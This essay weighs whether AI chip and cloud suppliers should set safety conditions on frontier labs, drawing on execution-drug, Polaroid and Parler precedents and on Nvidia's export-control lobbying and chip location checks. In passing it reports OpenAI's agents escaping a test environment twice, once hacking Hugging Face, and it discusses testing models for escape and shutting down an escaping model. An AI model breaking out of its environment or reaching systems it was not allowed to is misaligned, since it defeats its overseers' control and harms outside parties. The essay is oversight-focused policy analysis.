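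Suppliers may object, with reason, that they aren't qualified to judge the answers and that labs would soon learn to write reassuring ones. Banks have a similar problem when they can't check a borrower's accounts line by line, so they ask for independently audited accounts. An outside evaluator could likewise examine a lab once and report to all its suppliers. The lab could then keep its secrets from competitors, and chipmakers wouldn't need to become experts on AI safety.

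Auditors sometimes approve bad accounts to keep a client, so the lab shouldn't be able to choose a lenient evaluator or dismiss a strict one. An evaluator can't certify that a frontier model is safe, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's report show, but it can find more ordinary failures, such as a test the lab skipped or a fault the lab promised to fix and didn't.

A cloud provider could ask for a new report whenever a lab planned a much larger training run, and a chipmaker could ask before each large order. The cost would be small, since Nvidia has checked whether its customers across several Asian countries were genuine businesses, and there are far fewer frontier labs to visit.

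## When should a supplier refuse a sale or attach safety conditions?

In October 2026 a Bloomberg interviewer asked Jensen Huang whether Nvidia would stop supplying an irresponsible AI developer. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he replied, according to The Straits Times. He said he would talk to the developer first, because Nvidia doesn't run other people's companies. He also said that Nvidia's technology is general-purpose and that there is a limit to how far the company will judge what customers do with it.

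Talking first is sensible, but Huang didn't say what would make a developer unsafe, or how long talks could go on before deliveries stopped. He had come closer to a test in September, when he told the journalist Ezra Klein that if labs have no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems*. By then OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which Nvidia now owns. Three days after the interview appeared, Fortune reported that the agents had escaped again and that OpenAI was pausing its training for a second time. OpenAI could fairly reply that a company that can pause is still in control. But less than three weeks later Huang was still calling the irresponsible developer hypothetical, and it is hard to tell what would lead him to consider a real developer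 irresponsible.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Klein that labs are "companies with agency", which can decide not to launch a product they think is unsafe. He is right, and Nvidia can also refuse to ship its chips. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers*, points out that Nvidia already makes such judgments when it decides which companies in parts of Asia may buy them.

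A supplier can also support safety research without requiring anything of its customers, as Nvidia is doing with its gift of computing time to British researchers. According to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*, Nvidia's cloud partners will provide the time, but Nvidia had not chosen them or agreed terms when it announced the gift. The researchers will work on making AI agents secure, partly with Nvidia's own software, and their results could help every lab.

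### From a question to a refusal

A supplier that is worried about a lab has at least six options, which become more severe down the table.

| Response | What the supplier needs to know | What it costs the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Who the lab is and roughly what it is building | Staff time and some awkwardness |
| Require disclosure | Which incidents and test results matter, and how to keep them secret | A small confidential team, and perhaps a customer who prefers fewer questions |
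| Make supply depend on outside testing or better security | What a competent test looks like, and whether the lab passed | Evaluators' fees and some late deliveries |
| Ration | How careful each lab is compared with the others | Little while other buyers are waiting |
| Suspend | That there is a particular danger now, and what would end it | Income during the suspension, and perhaps damages for breach of contract |
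| Refuse | That no condition it can enforce would make the sale acceptable | The customer, and part of the value of any stake in it |

A supplier may ask a lab the same questions whether or not their contract requires disclosure. The lab can decline to answer unless the contract requires it, in which case silence or a false answer is a breach. The breach gives the supplier grounds to end the deal without having to prove that the lab's models are dangerous.

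A condition is only useful if the supplier can tell whether the lab has met it. A promise to "develop AI responsibly" would fail, because the lab and the supplier could disagree about whether the lab had kept it. A lab could instead agree that, before its own staff start using each new model, outside evaluators will test whether the model can break out of its test environment. A security condition might require that no single employee can copy a finished model.

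Chipmakers already ration chips when they can't fill every order. Suppose one has 300,000 accelerators and three labs want 150,000 each. It could give each lab 100,000, or give the two careful labs 125,000 each and the careless one 50,000. It would sell every chip either way, so the second plan costs it nothing this year. Rationing also lets a supplier slow a lab down without proving that the lab deserves no chips at all. However, a supplier might favor labs it owns shares in by calling them careful.

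Suspension can be much more expensive. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the computers it is renting are ready, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that such rentals now bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. Most of the income SpaceX would lose in a suspension would be profit, because it has already paid for the buildings and chips. An analyst quoted in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) estimated that the first, smaller deal would bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year, including more than $2.5 billion in cash profit.

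But SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because compute is scarce. The deal has more than doubled since then, so finding new customers might take longer. Even so, a supplier can't reasonably tell critics that refusing a customer would be ruinous if it has assured investors that it could easily replace one.

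Some critics will think that building frontier AI at today's pace is wrong however carefully a lab does it. On that view, a supplier that insists on tests is still helping to do wrong, and only refusing the sale would avoid this. Conditions make most sense if the work could be acceptable when done better. A supplier that is unsure which view is right still has a reason to set conditions, since they reduce the danger either way, but it shouldn't assume that they make the sale acceptable.

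### Musk's right to take the computers back

Few supply contracts for frontier AI are public, and no supplier has shown that any of its contracts depends on a lab's safety. The closest thing to such a condition is a post on X by Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX leased Anthropic its Colossus 1 data center, with about 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, in May 2026. Musk wrote that he had spent a lot of time with Anthropic's senior staff the week before to learn how they ensure Claude is good for humanity, and that they had impressed him. He added that SpaceX reserved "the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

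This goes further than Huang's pledge, because Musk made inquiries before the deal and named a condition when he announced it. But the companies' press release didn't mention the condition, and nobody has confirmed that the contract contains it, according to Euronews (2026). The software developer Simon Willison presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harming humanity, and calls this a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic.

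The contract matters because SpaceX can't yet use its ordinary right to leave. Under the terms Anthropic disclosed in October, either side can end an agreement with 90 days' notice, but can't give that notice until a fixed period ends, in January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other. Unless another clause allows it, SpaceX couldn't take back any of the computers until about April 2027, whatever Anthropic's models did in the meantime.

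A supplier can also use a right to withdraw for purposes unrelated to safety. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested in November that if compute became scarcer, SpaceX could cancel its deal with Anthropic and offer the same computers at two or three times the price. Musk answered that the clause works both ways, since SpaceX would earn less if compute became cheap, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese news report. If an investor already sees an exit clause as a way to raise prices, a lab has reason to fear one that its supplier can invoke over anything the supplier considers harmful.

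A better clause would name the events that trigger it, such as a model escaping onto the internet, and let an independent evaluator decide whether one had occurred. It would give the lab a fixed time to fix the problem unless the danger was immediate. It would also bar the supplier from raising the price during the dispute or using the idle machines to train a competing model, so that it would gain nothing from a false alarm.

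### Execution drugs, passbooks and Parler

American prisons carry out most executions by lethal injection, and for decades they used ordinary medical drugs. Hospira, the only American maker of the anesthetic sodium thiopental, left the market for the drug in January 2011. It had planned to move production to Italy, but the authorities there wanted a guarantee that no prison would use the drug in an execution, and Hospira couldn't give one. Its withdrawal cut off the supply to hospitals as well as prisons.

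In July 2011, the Danish company Lundbeck restricted sales of pentobarbital. This was less harmful than ending sales, which would have abandoned the people with severe epilepsy who need the drug, and Lundbeck didn't want to do that. It began reviewing every order and refusing those from prisons in states that carried out executions. Other buyers had to promise in writing not to resell the drug without permission. By 2016, more than 20 companies had adopted restrictions. Pfizer tightened its own that year, and states lost their last open-market source of approved drugs for executions.

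The drugmakers kept most of their products out of executions and forced many states to postpone executions. Executions fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016, though juries were also imposing fewer death sentences. Some states then bought drugs from small pharmacies that mix them to order, and passed laws to hide the sellers' names. Alabama began using nitrogen gas in 2024. The United States carried out more than 40 executions in 2025, so the restrictions delayed executions for some years but did not end them.

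Polaroid tried setting conditions on its business in apartheid South Africa instead of leaving. In 1970 two of its Black employees, Caroline Hunter and Ken Williams, found that South Africa was using the company's instant photographs in the passbooks that controlled where Black people could live and work. They organized a protest and called for a boycott. Polaroid sent a group of employees to South Africa and announced in January 1971, a month before it fired Hunter, that it would stay as an experiment. It would sell nothing to the government, and its local distributor, Frank & Hirsch, would pay Black workers better and train them for more senior jobs.

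The workers did get raises, and Polaroid gave money for Black students' education. But in November 1977 *The Boston Globe* reported that Frank & Hirsch had been secretly selling to the government, and Polaroid stopped supplying the firm. Polaroid's main condition had relied on a promise from Frank & Hirsch, which profited by breaking it. Polaroid's departure didn't end the passbooks, which lasted until 1986, but it was one of the first American companies to leave over apartheid, and many followed in the 1980s.

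Amazon was much quicker with the social network Parler. On January 9, 2021, three days after a mob stormed the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would stop hosting the site the next day. It had been reporting violent posts to Parler for weeks and cited 98 of them. Parler sued, but a judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. The site was down for about five weeks before it returned with another host.

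Apple removed Parler's app at the same time, but its refusal achieved more because it told Parler how to come back. Amazon could say that it had stopped helping to spread threats at a tense moment. Apple also got Parler to agree to stricter moderation and let the app back that spring, although Parler hid some posts from iPhone users that it still showed to others.

These cases support Lundbeck's approach, which kept the drug available to patients but required buyers to make promises before receiving it. Chip suppliers have an advantage over Lundbeck because an execution takes only a few vials, while training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. Polaroid's experience suggests that someone other than the customer or its distributor has to check whether the promises are kept.

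### Is a chip company fit to judge a lab?

Suppliers know much less about AI safety than the labs do, so a chipmaker's managers might refuse to sell to a careful lab because of a frightening headline. Outside evaluators would make up for much of this ignorance, and a supplier can also confine itself to facts it can check, such as whether a test took place. The supplier's ignorance is a stronger objection when it refuses a sale because of its own forecast of what a model will do.

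Even a supplier with excellent advisers would be using power that nobody elected it to use. Roytburg notes that Musk's condition, if he can enforce it, gives the head of a competing AI company leverage over one of the leading labs. Three months before the deal, Musk had called Anthropic "evil". His own company's record does little to qualify him to judge others. According to Euronews, its chatbot, Grok, produced at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days early in 2026.

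Suppliers already have a good deal of power over AI labs. They decide who gets scarce chips first, and a lab may never learn why it had to wait. Suppliers could make this power less arbitrary by publishing their safety conditions, applying them to every lab and letting labs appeal to someone independent, though the rules still wouldn't be democratic. A supplier is easiest to defend when it holds a lab to a promise the lab has already made to the public, because the supplier then isn't imposing its own idea of safety.

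### May suppliers act together?

A lab that one supplier turns away may buy from another, so suppliers would have more influence if they refused together. But American courts may treat an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer as an illegal boycott.

Four chatbot subscribers already brought a lawsuit of this kind against the labs on September 18, 2026, suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, and argue that the slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself for safety, but say that competitors aren't allowed to agree to do it together.

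The heads of the labs disagreed about how much of an obstacle this was. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that labs could discuss some safety questions, while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before it began, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

If the plaintiffs' distinction is right, Nvidia and AMD could each decide independently to sell only to labs that accept outside testing. They would take a much greater legal risk if they met to choose which lab to cut off. An independent body could also publish a testing standard that each supplier was free to adopt. Courts are usually more tolerant of common standards than of boycotts, though competitors can abuse standards, for example by writing one that only their favorite customers can meet.

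The drugmakers' restrictions worked even though each company could set its own. One company after another refused to supply states that wanted drugs for executions, whether or not the companies had discussed it with each other.

### Customers who leave and people who get hurt

A supplier that sets conditions can lose business. Anthropic, which supplied Claude to the US Department of War, clashed with the department over military use of the model. By June 2026, after about three months, the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other companies' models and said it would no longer depend on one provider, according to Fortune (2026).

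How hard a supplier is to replace varies a great deal along the supply chain. Switching from one company's models to another's is much easier than replacing a hundred thousand chips during a shortage. Whether a customer leaves also depends on how burdensome the safety condition is. A lab won't spend a year adapting its software to new chips to avoid a three-week test, and if one did, its next supplier should ask why. A supplier might still lose a customer over a condition, and if the condition was reasonable, it should accept the loss.

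Abrupt refusals can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. In 2013 Missouri planned to execute a man with propofol, one of the most widely used anesthetics in American hospitals. Most of the country's supply came from Europe, and the European Union might have restricted exports if the execution had gone ahead. The governor postponed it. The threat of restrictions worked only because they could have harmed thousands of surgical patients.

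Holding back new chips is much less likely to cause such harm, because hospitals and businesses can keep using the models that already run on the old ones. A cloud provider has to be more careful. It could stop only the lab's new training runs, and if it meant to end the contract altogether, it could give the lab's customers time to move. If a model were escaping, giving notice could let it do more damage, so the provider would be right to switch off the machines first and explain afterward, as long as everyone already knew from the contract that this might happen.

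### Conditions set by governments

Many of these problems would shrink if a government set the conditions. A law could forbid suppliers from delivering very large amounts of compute to a lab whose models had not passed an independent test. Labs couldn't avoid the law by switching domestic suppliers, suppliers wouldn't need a secret agreement, and voters could remove the politicians responsible. The US government already attaches conditions when it licenses chip sales to China.

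Governments can set bad conditions too. They might favor a company that supports them or punish one that doesn't, and the Department of War's quarrel with Anthropic gives American labs reason to fear this. Officials may also approve any sale that brings in money, as they often have with weapons. The law should therefore require officials to publish their reasons and let a court review them.

No such law was close in the autumn of 2026. Fortune reported that President Trump had rejected the labs' calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". The government has said it doesn't want to act, so suppliers can't excuse themselves by waiting for it. They could still prepare for a government that does want to act, for example by writing contracts in which a legal safety standard replaces the supplier's own as soon as one exists.

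### A lab skips its safety test

Suppose a lab has publicly promised that its staff won't use a new model until outside evaluators have tested whether it can escape. The lab's contract with a chipmaker repeats the promise and lets the chipmaker delay deliveries if the lab breaks it. Shortly before it is due to deliver $2 billion worth of accelerators, the chipmaker learns that the lab's engineers have spent a week using a new model that nobody has tested.

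The chipmaker should ask for an explanation, as Huang would, but give the lab a few days to answer. For example, the lab may have replaced the old test with a stricter one and forgotten to tell anybody. If the evaluators confirm this, the chipmaker can deliver on time.

Now suppose the lab admits that it skipped the test because a competitor was about to release a better model. The chipmaker should hold the delivery until the evaluators have finished. Say the delay lasts three weeks, the chipmaker could earn 6 percent a year on the delayed payment, and the chips will be useful for five years, or 260 weeks.

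Chipmaker's loss: $2 billion × 0.06 × 3/52 ≈ $7 million

Lab's loss: $2 billion × 3/260 ≈ $23 million

The lab also falls three weeks further behind its competitor, which may worry it more than the $23 million. But neither company is in danger of ruin, so the chipmaker's threat is credible. A threat never to sell to the lab again would be less credible, because carrying it out would cost the chipmaker much more.

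Keeping the chips in a warehouse does not stop the engineers from using the model they already have. The chipmaker should therefore insist that the lab stop using it, or move it to machines with no outside connection, until the test is over. The lab's cloud provider is better placed than the chipmaker to confirm that the lab has complied. The contract should allow the chipmaker to tell the provider about the missed test, and each company can then decide for itself what to do.

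If the model fails the test, the chipmaker should delay delivery until the lab has fixed the fault and the evaluators have checked the fix, because more chips would let the lab run more copies of a model that can escape. If the lab refuses to run the test at all, the chipmaker should sell the chips to the next customer in the queue and accept no new orders from the lab until it agrees to run it.

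The choice is harder if the contract doesn't mention safety, because withholding the chips may be a breach and the chipmaker could owe the lab damages. If the lab has missed a test but there is no other sign of danger, the chipmaker might reasonably deliver this order and refuse the next one unless the lab accepts a testing clause. If the chipmaker also has evidence that the model has tried to escape, it should withhold the chips and risk a lawsuit. A chipmaker that had guaranteed the lab's campus, as Nvidia has in Ohio, would be tempted to accept the lab's excuses too easily, so it should leave the decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the sale.

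A lab that falsely said it had run the test would deserve a harsher response than one that admitted skipping it. Every condition depends partly on what the lab reports, and the chipmaker could no longer trust those reports. The chipmaker should refuse further sales until the lab lets independent inspectors examine its records.

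## May chipmakers lobby against export controls and chip-security rules?

Huang testified to senators in December 2026 that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully." He also told them what he thinks the policy should be, beginning with the principle that America does best when the world's AI runs on American technology. Nvidia has spent millions of dollars promoting its views in Washington. A company may try to change the law it obeys, but if it does, it can't treat obedience as its whole duty.

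### Is it enough to obey the law?

There is a good argument for leaving policy to the government. Officials have secret intelligence about China's military, and voters can remove the politicians who appoint them. In 1970 the economist Milton Friedman argued that executives should make as much money as they can within the law and ordinary ethical custom. If Nvidia refused lawful sales because of its own views on national security, it would be making policy decisions that nobody authorized it to make.

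That argument assumes that the company didn't influence the rules. When Nvidia halted chip sales it wanted to make, it could truthfully say it was only obeying the law. But if sales that it lobbied the government to allow cause harm, it can't defend them only by saying they were legal. It may have had good reasons for lobbying, but it has to give them.

The law also has gaps. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Heath defends profit-seeking because competition usually makes it benefit everyone else. That defense fails when a firm profits by, say, polluting a river or misleading its customers. Regulators try to prevent such conduct but can't foresee every form of it, so Heath argues that firms shouldn't exploit the gaps.

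Nvidia has sold chips through such a gap. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that had both high speed and fast links to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, and later the H800, which did AI arithmetic as fast as its best chips but had slower links. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train V3, the basis of the model that made it famous. The government restricted both chips a year after the first rule.

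Nvidia broke no law by selling the H800, and officials who set a numerical limit should expect companies to design products just below it. But the officials wanted to make it harder for China to train large models, and the H800 was still very good for that, as Nvidia's engineers must have known. By Heath's standard, Nvidia should not have sold it. The later H20 is harder to judge. It had only about 15 percent of the H100's speed, though its fast memory made it good at running trained models. Officials knew about it and left it legal for more than a year, which a company could reasonably take as consent.

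### The main disputes since 2025

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. The rule would have let 18 close allies buy AI chips freely, kept them from China and capped how many most other countries could buy. Nvidia called it misguided and argued that it would cover technology already common in gaming computers and drive friendly countries to other suppliers. Nvidia had a reasonable case, since the caps would have applied even to countries such as Switzerland and Poland. The company was fairly new to lobbying and, according to Fortune (2025), had spent only $90,000 on it in 2022 and $500,000 in 2023. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying.

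The dispute over the H20 took longer. Two unnamed sources told Feng and Allyn (2025) of NPR that in April 2025 the White House shelved a plan to restrict the chip after Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club. Within days the government told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20 after all, so any effect the dinner had was brief. Huang argued that the restriction would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. In July he announced that the administration had agreed to let sales resume, as Kurtenbach (2025) reports in *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips*.

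Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang met separately with Trump and Republican senators on December 3, 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025). Five days later, Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 chip. Nvidia's in-house lobbying team reported spending $4.97 million in 2025, about ten times the 2023 figure, according to Pritchard's *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (2026). By December 2026, Washington still allowed H200 sales case by case, but Nvidia had stopped making them, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in its latest quarter.

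Huang was also fighting the GAIN AI Act at the time of those meetings. The bill, by Republican senator Jim Banks, would have made chipmakers offer their most powerful chips to American customers before selling them to China. Shanthi M's *Nvidia May Have Just Scored Big In DC* (2025) reports that Nvidia objected that the bill would restrict competition in every industry that uses mainstream computing chips. The White House also reportedly urged Congress to oppose the bill. Lawmakers left it out of that year's defense bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025).

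Nvidia spent $1.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, a site that follows Congress, and $1.46 million in the fourth, according to the data company Quiver Quantitative. At the 2026 hearing, Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million against his bill, the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia's in-house team spent roughly that much on all issues combined in 2025, so only part of it can have gone toward opposing the bill.

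The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check where exported AI chips are. Nvidia (2026) disclosed $1.29 million in lobbying costs for the first quarter of 2026 and listed the bill among the subjects, but did not say which side it took. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports that Nvidia spent $1.25 million on lobbying in the second quarter. Nvidia's trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, openly opposed the bill.

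On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other measures to the annual defense bill. Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the lawmakers needed. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. None of the three had become law by December 5. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), an advocate for AI safety legislation put the chance that at least a couple would pass at up to 65 percent.

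Lobbying spending is a poor measure of Nvidia's influence. CBS News put the company's total at $10.5 million, though Pritchard couldn't trace $3.7 million of that in the filings. At the rate of its latest quarter, Nvidia makes $10.5 million in profit in about 21 minutes. Access to the president may matter more. According to Mollman and Feldman, Trump called Huang twice while Huang was briefly out of his job in November 2026.

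### How a chip can show where it is

A chip can give evidence of its location because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a key that only it holds and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. The random number stops anyone from recording an answer in advance, and the key stops another computer from answering for the chip.

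Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in a fiber-optic cable. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply after 10 milliseconds. The signal had to go there and back:

10 × 200 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can be at most about 1,000 kilometers away by cable. Even if the signal traveled through the air at 300 kilometers per millisecond, the limit would be 1,500 kilometers. The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer by cable.

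A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because indirect cable routes and busy computers can make a chip look further away than it is. They can't make a smuggled chip look nearer. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. A smuggler might try to steal the key from the chip and put it in a computer near the server, which is difficult but perhaps not impossible. He could also disconnect the chip. Somebody then has to ask the registered owner why it has stopped replying, since it may only be broken.

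As drafted, the Chip Security Act would accept, instead of such signals, inspections or statements from the companies that hold the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarizes an *MIT Technology Review* article.

A remote off switch lets someone outside the data center stop a chip, either by sending a command or by withholding a permission the chip needs to keep running. A chip that only reports its location keeps working wherever it is. If it is somewhere it shouldn't be, officials can investigate the owner, and the chipmaker can refuse the owner's next order.

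### Nvidia's case against built-in controls

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips have no kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways in) and shouldn't have any. He argued that hackers would eventually get in through any backdoor built for a government. His example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s device that encrypted telephone calls but let the US government decode them with stored keys. A researcher soon found a flaw in it, and the project failed. Reber also warned that such controls would destroy trust in American technology.

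The security argument against an off switch is strong. Hospitals and banks run on these chips, and anyone who stole one master key might be able to shut down thousands of machines. Location checks are much less dangerous, because the server needs only a signature and a time, and doesn't have to read the customer's data or interfere with the work. New code can always contain mistakes, but Nvidia could publish the design and invite outsiders to attack it. Knowing a data center's location would also be of little use to an enemy, since satellites can already photograph it.

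Nvidia has better evidence for its claim that buyers would lose trust in its chips. On July 31, 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the company over fears that its H20 chips could be tracked, as Tang (2025) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. American lawmakers had only proposed tracking at that point. But supporters of the Chip Security Act want to keep the best chips out of China, so they will not mind much if buyers there are nervous. A buyer in Malaysia with nothing to hide loses little from a location check, but it may reasonably fear that an off switch will come next. Congress could address that fear by forbidding anyone to use the system to disable chips.

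Nvidia has since moved toward tracking chips. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets data centers monitor their chips. On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang's hearing, it said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software, which can keep track of chips for government audits, according to Faisal. Dille (2026) reports on the wider package in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*. Nvidia evidently expects its customers to accept some monitoring, so it can't easily argue that they would all refuse it. However, software that the owner installs is easier to tamper with than a check inside the chip.

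### Do export controls do more good than harm?

Supporters say export controls slow a dangerous rival. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. He had no reason to praise American policy. With fewer chips, Chinese labs can also run fewer experiments, and the Chinese army can run fewer copies of a finished model.

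The military argument for export controls is weaker for small projects, because controls limit these much less effectively than large ones. A drone needs very little computing power to recognize a target, and an army could get enough chips for many such uses from smugglers or from Huawei.

Opponents, including Huang, say that controls give Huawei the customers Nvidia must turn away and take away America's influence over Chinese engineers. DeepSeek's work with Huawei shows that this has already begun.

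But Huawei already has enough customers and is short of advanced chipmaking machines and memory, so extra demand can't help it much yet. The demand does give Huawei money and a reason to keep trying, so the opponents may still be right about the 2030s, even if Huawei gains little in 2026. China was also funding its own chip industry long before 2022, and would probably have continued even if Nvidia had kept selling chips there.

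The argument that selling chips to China gives the United States influence has another weakness. If Chinese labs depend on American chips, Washington can press them by threatening to withhold the chips, which would be an export control. If it promised never to impose one, it would give up much of that influence. Some influence would remain, because engineers who use the same tools share habits and standards, and some of them talk to one another.

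Controls also cause political problems, both abroad and at home. Beijing denounced the three American measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Aaronson (2026), in *The case of Nvidia and the growing risk of AI and corruption*, argues that licensing such valuable exports tempts companies to buy favors and officials to sell them. This argument is stronger against case-by-case licenses than against a flat ban, because a ban leaves officials with fewer favors to sell.

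The export controls seem to be slowing China now, but they also seem likely to reduce US influence later, and nobody can yet measure by how much. Nvidia, like any informed person, can therefore honestly oppose them.

### What makes lobbying honest?

Companies should be free to lobby partly because they know things that lawmakers don't. A member of Congress who wants to require location checks in chips needs to talk to the people who make the chips. A company that hides what it knows when it lobbies defeats that purpose.

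Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the Chip Security Act, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could do what the bill required. He described their reaction as "Yeah, of course we can do this." In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the same requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

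Foster's account is one person's recollection, and Newsroom America notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. Other members of the association may have found the task harder, and requiring it could be unwise even if it is feasible. But if Foster is right, Nvidia should have told the rest of Congress what it told him, or asked its trade group to correct its letter. A lawmaker who heard "potentially infeasible" from the industry could easily have voted against a bill that the industry's largest member knew it could comply with.

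Huang's statements about smuggling raise a similar problem. In May 2025 he told reporters in Taiwan that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. He has since testified that he learned of the suspicions about Megaspeed that year, but he did not give the month. If he knew about them in May, his remark was misleading. If he found out later, he should have corrected it for the lawmakers who were then deciding whether chips needed tracking.

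Such statements are harder to check when they are made in private. In June 2026 Huang declined to testify in public about exports to China and offered senators a tour of Nvidia's headquarters, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales*. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a statement on the Senate Banking Committee's website that he had still found time for a private dinner with Republican senators. Private meetings are a normal part of lobbying, and companies have secrets to protect. Huang has also argued his case in public, for instance at a CSIS event (*NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, 2025) on the same day as one of his closed meetings. A company can show that it says the same thing in public and in private by publishing its position on each bill, with reasons, though American disclosure law doesn't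 require it to.

Unlike an argument, a donation gives an official a reason to agree that has nothing to do with whether the policy is good. It may be legal, and it may achieve nothing, as perhaps happened with the Mar-a-Lago dinner. But a company that says government should decide what is safe should want government to base that decision on evidence.

### Attacks on critics' motives

In the autumn of 2025 Nvidia campaigned against the GAIN AI Act by portraying it as left-wing paranoia spread by "AI doomers", people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. Banks, who wrote it, is a conservative Republican and called it an "America First amendment." Some groups that support chip controls do get money from donors worried about AI catastrophe, and critics can fairly point that out, but the funding is irrelevant to whether American companies were waiting for chips that Nvidia sold abroad.

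Earlier that year, Anthropic had mentioned smugglers who hid chips in a fake pregnancy bump and among live lobsters. Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales", but customs officers had reported both cases, which involved small numbers of ordinary processors and graphics cards. Nvidia was right that nobody could hide a two-ton AI system that way, and it would have been more persuasive if it had made only that point.

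This kind of attack is worse when it comes from a supplier whose products may endanger the people it mocks. Those people are asking the supplier to be careful, and lawmakers can use the label as an excuse to ignore them.

Heath would require more of Nvidia than honesty, because he holds that firms also have a duty not to oppose regulation that aims to correct market failures. The danger that a chip sale creates for outsiders is a textbook market failure, because neither the seller nor the buyer compensates them for it. Read strictly, Heath's rule would have required Nvidia to stay out of most of these disputes.

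That seems too strict, because a rule can worsen the problem it is meant to correct, and the company may be the first to notice. A more workable version would let Nvidia oppose a rule because it would fail or harm the public, but not because it would reduce sales. Executives are good at persuading themselves that a rule that hurts sales is also bad for the public. A useful test is whether the company offers another way to deal with the danger. Nvidia did offer Fleet Intelligence, but it didn't say it would make the software compulsory for foreign neoclouds until Congress was close to acting.

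### The labs have interests too

Some of Nvidia's biggest customers are lobbying for export controls. Aaronson reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft support legislation to limit Nvidia's exports to China, as does Google, which makes competing chips. The labs compete with Chinese models, and all these companies want more chips than they can get. The GAIN AI Act would have given them priority over Chinese buyers.

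Anthropic lobbied on that bill in the third quarter of 2025, when its quarterly lobbying spending first reached $1 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). In the second quarter of 2026 it spent $1.97 million, more than Nvidia. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts the combined total for Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter. Lawmakers therefore can't assume that all the money is on one side of the argument about chips.

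In September 2025, Anthropic also stopped serving companies under Chinese control, which it expected to cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. This is some evidence that its position on controls is sincere, though a lab that expects controls to weaken its Chinese competitors might think the lost revenue worthwhile.

The labs should therefore meet the same standard as Nvidia. If Anthropic asks Congress to keep chips out of China, it should say how many more chips it expects to get as a result. Amodei's comparison of selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea was no more careful than Nvidia's talk of doomers, although it exaggerated a danger rather than attacking people.

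Every side has a financial interest, but lawmakers can give extra weight to what a company says against its own interest. An Nvidia engineer who says that location checks would work is more credible on that point than a lab that wants them. A lab that wants controls deserves the same extra weight when it says a particular one would fail.
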